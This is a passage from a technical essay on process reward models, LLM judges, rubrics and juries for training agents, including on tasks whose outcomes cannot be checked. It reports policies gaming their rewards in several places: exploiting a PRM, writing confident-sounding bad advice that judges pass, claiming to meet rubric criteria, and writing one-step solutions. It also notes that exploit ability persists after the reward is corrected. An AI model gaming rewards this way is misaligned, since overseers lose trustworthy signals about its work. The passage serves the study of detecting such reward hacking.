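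Suppose one action in 1,000 contains a useless pattern that the judge scores 0.5 above everything else. With $\beta = 0.1$, the pattern's odds grow by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, and the policy produces it 13% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is about 22,000 and the share is 96%. A larger $\beta$ strengthens the penalty and limits the pattern, but it equally limits real improvements with the same score advantage. As in repeated rounds of DPO, the shifts add up if each round starts from the latest policy, so two rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ with an unchanged judge have the same effect as one at 0.05.

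Choudhury trained his agent with this penalty, but its success rate still fell from 82% to 70%. He also trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once the policy began to exploit one of them, but their scores all rose together.

Retraining the judge worked better. After each round, Choudhury ran the new agent, labelled its actions by how the runs ended, and trained the next PRM on them. Success on new household tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds. Within each round, success levelled off as the agent exploited the current PRM, and an updated PRM allowed it to improve again. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PRIME, which takes this further by deriving step rewards from outcome labels during training. Both approaches need an outcome check to supply the new labels.

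Retraining doesn't remove every exploit. Shihab and Afrin trained the Qwen PRM to give lower scores to the harmful edits they had found, then searched again on other problems. The share of problems with an exploit fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%. The largest score increase fell only from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, and the PRM's calibration got slightly worse. Retraining on randomly chosen harmful edits worked at least as well as retraining on the ones from their more elaborate search.

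### Exploits that outlast the correction

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested what happens when developers correct the reward after a model has learned to exploit it. When the researchers blocked two of three kinds of exploit, the model concentrated on the third. When they switched to a fully correct reward, the model stopped exploiting, but tests could still elicit its ability to exploit almost undiminished. The exploits returned quickly once the researchers restored the flawed reward.

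This matters for alignment because good behaviour under a corrected reward doesn't show that a model has lost the ability to exploit a flawed one. Uesato and colleagues recommended process supervision partly because it can catch faulty reasoning behind a right answer, but Tiwari and colleagues warn that training on PRM scores may instead reward reasoning that imitates mathematical style without its logic. People who read an agent's steps to check its work would then find faulty reasoning harder to spot.

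## Tasks where even the final result cannot be checked

Suppose a customer asks the refund agent whether to return a faulty laptop or have it repaired. The agent looks up the warranty, asks about the fault and recommends a repair, but nothing in the shop's database shows whether that was good advice. A research plan has the same problem until someone runs the experiments, and a negotiator who gets a 10% discount doesn't learn whether the seller would have agreed to 15%.

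### Why a judge has to replace the outcome check

Step scores are hard to trust on such tasks for four reasons, each of which builds on the one before:

- Monte Carlo labels, calibration against success rates and confirmation by rollout all need an outcome check.
- An open-ended task has no outcome check, so a judge must decide whether each attempt succeeded.
- A developer can test that judge only against other judges, whether people or models.
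- Agreement between judges is evidence that they are right only to the extent that they don't share errors.

Using a judge changes what a Monte Carlo label estimates. Suppose the judge passes good advice with probability TPR and bad advice with probability FPR, and a share $q$ of the rollouts from some step truly end in good advice. With $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$, the average label is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{K}{N}\right] = q\,\text{TPR} + (1-q)\,\text{FPR} = \text{FPR} + J\,q$$

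If TPR is 0.9 and FPR is 0.3, a step with $q = 0.2$ gets an average label of 0.42, and a step with $q = 0.5$ gets 0.60. The better step still ranks higher, so an imperfect judge can be useful. But extra rollouts bring the first step's label closer to 0.42, not to 0.20, and a PRM that outputs 0.42 for that step is perfectly calibrated to the judge's verdicts but overestimates $q$.

The ranking fails if the judge's errors depend on how the agent writes. Suppose the judge passes 60% of bad advice when the tone is confident. A step that only makes the agent sound more confident would then raise the label from 0.42 to 0.66. Confirming a step by rollout has the same weakness, because a continuation counts as a success whenever the judge approves it.

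### What agreement between judges shows

Suppose two judges are each 80% accurate at telling good advice from bad, a realistic figure. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three leading models scored 79 to 81 out of 100 when compared with medical and science graders, which is about how well people agree with one another.

If the two judges' errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. They agree on 68% of cases, and 94% of those agreements are right. If their errors are identical, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, so the second judge adds nothing. For errors with correlation $\rho$,

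$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.64 + 0.16\,\rho}{0.68 + 0.32\,\rho}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39. At that value, the two advice judges would agree 80% of the time, and 87% of their agreements would be right.

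Two independent judges with 89% accuracy would also agree 80% of the time, but over 98% of their agreements would be right. A developer therefore can't work out from the rate of agreement how far to trust the judges when they agree, and needs cases with known answers to do so.

Adding judges helps little. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel of $k$ judges is worth as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

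where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation. For the nine models this gives 2.2. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs that people dispute, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. On the same measure, though, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes.

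Shared errors are most harmful when the judge resembles the policy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would also have given.

### Expert labels

People make a better second judge because their errors are less like a model's, but they also disagree with one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) collected human ratings of essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. On a graded scale, a single rater matched the rounded average of the others in 51% to 73% of cases, depending on the dataset. The annotators of AgentProcessBench agreed on nearly nine in ten steps, but they had only three labels and the tasks had known results.

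Rao and Callison-Burch then compared the human ratings with those of several models, including Jev, the decision model that DM-PRM used to score steps. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the models agreed more with one another than with the people. When Jev was most confident but wrong, three language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same vendors also made those errors. Part of the disagreement between the models and the people may come from different standards, since most of the models gave lower ratings than the people did.

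Good agreement with people can be misleading, because a judge could achieve it by recognising a style. On answers to everyday questions, the models matched the human label 65% to 72% of the time, well above the 55% for individual raters. But a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched it 68% of the time.

A developer can still calibrate a judge on expert labels. In mathematics, a hundred labelled solutions were enough to calibrate correctness scores. The scores then predict what the experts would think of the laptop advice, which is useful, but they don't show whether the advice works.

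### Written rubrics

*Reward Engine* (2026) gives the example of a weekly report with a completion rate of 92%, although the source data give 78%. The report can pass a judge that grades it as a whole, because such verdicts depend on presentation. A rubric avoids this by listing separate criteria, much like Web-Shepherd's checklists. If $s_k$ is 1 when the judge finds criterion $k$ met and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

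$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Some criteria have a right answer even when the task as a whole doesn't. A judge can check the completion rate against the source data, or the agent's reading of the warranty against its text. Being able to check such criteria is the best reason to use rubrics, for steps as well as for finished work. *Dr.Credit* (2026) derives credit for individual research steps from the rubric for the final report, and its agents beat other open research agents on benchmarks that are also scored with rubrics.

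Software repair offers a stricter test because the project's own tests show whether a fix works. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model read each run of a coding agent and score seven qualities from 0 to 1. One quality, with a weight of 0.15, concerns the fix. The other six concern how the agent checked its own work, such as whether it reproduced the bug and took failed tests seriously. Each run gets a single score, but that score mostly measures the process.

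The agent solved 61.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified before this training, 69.1% after training on test results and 69.7% with the rubric reward. The difference between the last two results is about three tasks in 500, too few to credit to the rubric with any confidence. But the judge's average score and the share of solved tasks rose together during training, so there was no sign of reward hacking.

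That result is hard to apply to the laptop advice. Where possible, Peng and colleagues gave the judge the names of the official tests and a correct fix, because they considered grading without such a reference unreliable. They also needed the test results to tell whether a rising rubric score meant better software. On the rubric alone, an agent with exemplary testing habits but a wrong fix could in principle score 0.85, while one with a correct fix and no testing would score 0.15.

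Policies also learn to exploit rubrics. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a judge gave high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct or to meet the criteria. For 41.2% of the prompts, all eight answers from one trained model got full marks. The rubric gives GRPO no training signal on those prompts, even if some answers are much better than others.

### Scores from another model's probabilities

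Two recent methods need neither labels nor criteria. They take the reward from the probabilities that a language model assigns to text.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses this idea to train a PRM called uPRM. For each possible position $j$ of the first error, the method writes a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after step $j$. It then adds up the log-probabilities that a 14-billion-parameter model assigns to those signs:

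$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^{+}$$

The method scores about 13 solutions together, so that the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones, and trains the PRM to choose the error positions with the highest joint score. At first, this rewarded consistency over accuracy. Marking every solution flawless, or every solution wrong from the first step, could produce a high score whatever the true errors were. The researchers had to add a penalty to prevent this.

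On ProcessBench, uPRM's F1 averaged 48, ranging from 58 on grade-school problems to 40 on the hardest set. The same language model averaged 37 when it scored each solution separately. uPRM achieved this gain without any labels, but its average is still below the 56.5 of Zhang and colleagues' PRM, which was trained on human labels. In best-of-8 selection, uPRM scored 60.1% and the supervised PRMs scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. This mainly confirms that selection hardly separates good step judges from mediocre ones.

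Two mathematics models trained by reinforcement learning on uPRM's scores alone showed no visible reward hacking. The larger one reached 82.9% on MATH-500, compared with 80.1% when trained on known answers. A general-purpose model hacked the reward after about 100 rounds. It learned to write one correct opening step and stop, which uPRM scored as high as 0.99. With another PRM, trained on uPRM's labels by the standard method, the policy instead wrote its whole solution as a single step.

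Anyone who reads a few outputs will notice a one-sentence solution, but a slower decline, like the fall from 82% to 70% in Choudhury's household agent, is much harder to notice without an outcome check.

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, applied a similar idea to open-ended requests. A second model $\pi_\phi$, usually from another family, reads the policy's answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. The reward for each token is the log-probability that this model gives it:

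$$r_t = \log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The policy therefore earns more for text to which the second model assigns a higher probability, so common advice scores higher than correct but unusual advice. If that model gives a probability of 0.5 to the word "return" and 0.05 to the word "repair", the rewards are −0.69 and −3.00, even if a repair is the better choice for this laptop.

Gorbett and Shirazi trained six small models, each using a second model's judgement. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the trained models' answers to 805 requests with those of the untrained versions. The trained models won 52.5% to 71.4% of the comparisons. As a control, Gorbett and Shirazi trained one of the six with a second model whose weights were random, and it still won 55.8%. With real second models, it won between 59% and 70%, so the second model's knowledge does matter. But three of the six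 main results are below 55.8%, and the control covered only one starting model, so the second model's judgement may contribute little to the smaller gains.

Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that the reward measures how predictable an answer is, not whether it is correct, and that they didn't test long training runs. The two models that judged the results may also favour predictable text, in which case they would share the reward's main error.

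### Juries of different models

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had several models from different families solve each problem separately and took the most common answer, so no model had to grade another. This jury was right on 56.7% of 30 competition problems from the 2024 AIME, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among 12 answers from one model and 30.0% when that model scored its own 12 answers. The jury also matched the best trained reward model in mathematics and beat it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

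The jury works because wrong answers scatter. If four models make four different mistakes, no mistake wins the vote. Let $s$ be the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most popular wrong answer. The chance that all $M$ models agree on that answer is then

$$s^M \times \Pr(\text{all } M \text{ are wrong})$$

Voting cannot detect these cases. Liu found none on AIME, 3% on GPQA and 14% on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro is a general-knowledge test with ten answer options, which make it easier for wrong answers to match.

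A judge deciding whether advice is good or bad can be wrong in only one way, so $s = 1$. Suppose three judges are each 80% accurate and their errors have Kohli's correlation of 0.39. In Liu's statistical model, all three are wrong together 6.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. This helps explain why Liu's jury did so well while Kohli's nine judges, who had only three labels to choose from, barely beat the best single judge.

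A jury of models also cannot easily go back to solving the task and comparing answers. Four models asked for a research plan will write four different plans, and someone must then judge which of them amount to the same idea.

### Does success on checkable tasks carry over?

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from tasks whose results can be checked. uPRM's tests are all in mathematics, Liu's seven main benchmarks all have known answers, and Orchard's coding tasks have tests. Such results show that a method can draw out knowledge already in the models. They support using it on open-ended work only if models' errors are no more alike there than on the tasks tested. Liu found a higher rate of shared errors in science than in mathematics, which gives some reason to doubt this.

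*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of transfer. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts, varying the prompts and the reward separately. The reward came either from a program that checked the answer or from a reward model that was trained on human preferences and never received the correct answer.

| Training prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
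|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat, with the reward model scoring the answers, improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics with known answers. This is good evidence that training with a learned judge can produce real improvement, because the mathematics scores don't depend on any judge's opinion. The open-ended results are weaker evidence, since language models judged both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Yin and colleagues scored whole answers rather than steps, and each run lasted only 60 rounds of updates.

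Two other studies of open-ended work suggest different conclusions. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a model learned to write research plans by grading itself against rubrics that another model had extracted from scientific papers. Machine-learning experts found its plans significantly better than those of the untrained model. The experts are a far more independent check than a second language model, but they judged written plans, not experimental results.

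*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model on rubrics for clinical advice. Its answers covered 5 points more of the rubric's criteria, but their appropriateness fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. Judging without a rubric, models from two families both preferred the untrained model's answers. They preferred the trained model's answers in dialogue and writing, and disagreed with each other in science. The same kind of training can therefore raise the training score in two open-ended fields while improving answers in one and making them worse in the other.

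### Is judging easier than doing?

The case for relying on a model's judgement starts with the fact that people often recognise a good plan they couldn't have written. Unlike the policy, a judge can also read the finished work, compare alternatives and use a rubric drawn from published research. The judge can make some mistakes, because training averages over many judgements and will improve the policy if the judge favours the better action on average in each kind of situation. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training can work despite erroneous rewards, though it also notes that rubric-based rewards depend strongly on the quality of the judge. The best support for this view comes from Yin and colleagues' mathematics results and the experts' verdict on the research plans.

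Judging an answer isn't always easier than producing one. In Liu's experiments, using a model's own scores to choose among its answers worked no better than taking a majority vote, and usually worse. A model that cannot work out why a laptop keeps overheating will struggle to recognise a correct diagnosis.

The opposing case accepts that a judge may be good on average and asks what happens when a policy trains against it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Suppose two judges have a bias $B$ in common and separate biases $b_1$ and $b_2$. Leaving out the noise, their scores for work of true quality $r$ are

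$$J_1 = r + B + b_1, \qquad J_2 = r + B + b_2, \qquad J_1 - J_2 = b_1 - b_2$$

The shared bias cancels out of the difference. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses such a difference to detect reward hacking, comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another family every 20 training steps. A fixed bias can't make one score rise while the other falls, so a widening gap is good evidence of reward hacking. But if the policy learns to exploit $B$, both scores rise together and the check misses it. In the clinical study, scores from a judge in the same family as the training judge showed a smaller loss than the other judges' scores did.

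A developer can therefore detect an exploit only if at least one available judge isn't vulnerable to it, which limits how far training can safely go. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that rewards become more open to shared errors and exploitation as they rest less on independent evidence.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about a judge's typical accuracy and the second is about the errors that a model learns to exploit over long training. Typical accuracy is mostly what matters when a judge picks the best of four pieces of laptop advice. When a model is trained for thousands of updates on the same judge's scores, the result depends on the worst errors the judge shares with other models, and a high rate of agreement with those models is almost no evidence about such errors.

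A developer who is willing to wait can usually get some independent evidence. The shop could contact a random sample of customers after six months and ask whether their repaired laptops still work. That won't show how a return would have turned out for the same customers, but assigning advice at random and comparing the groups would give an estimate. A few hundred cases are too few to train on and arrive too late to guide each update, but they can show whether advice that the judge scores highly leads to better outcomes.
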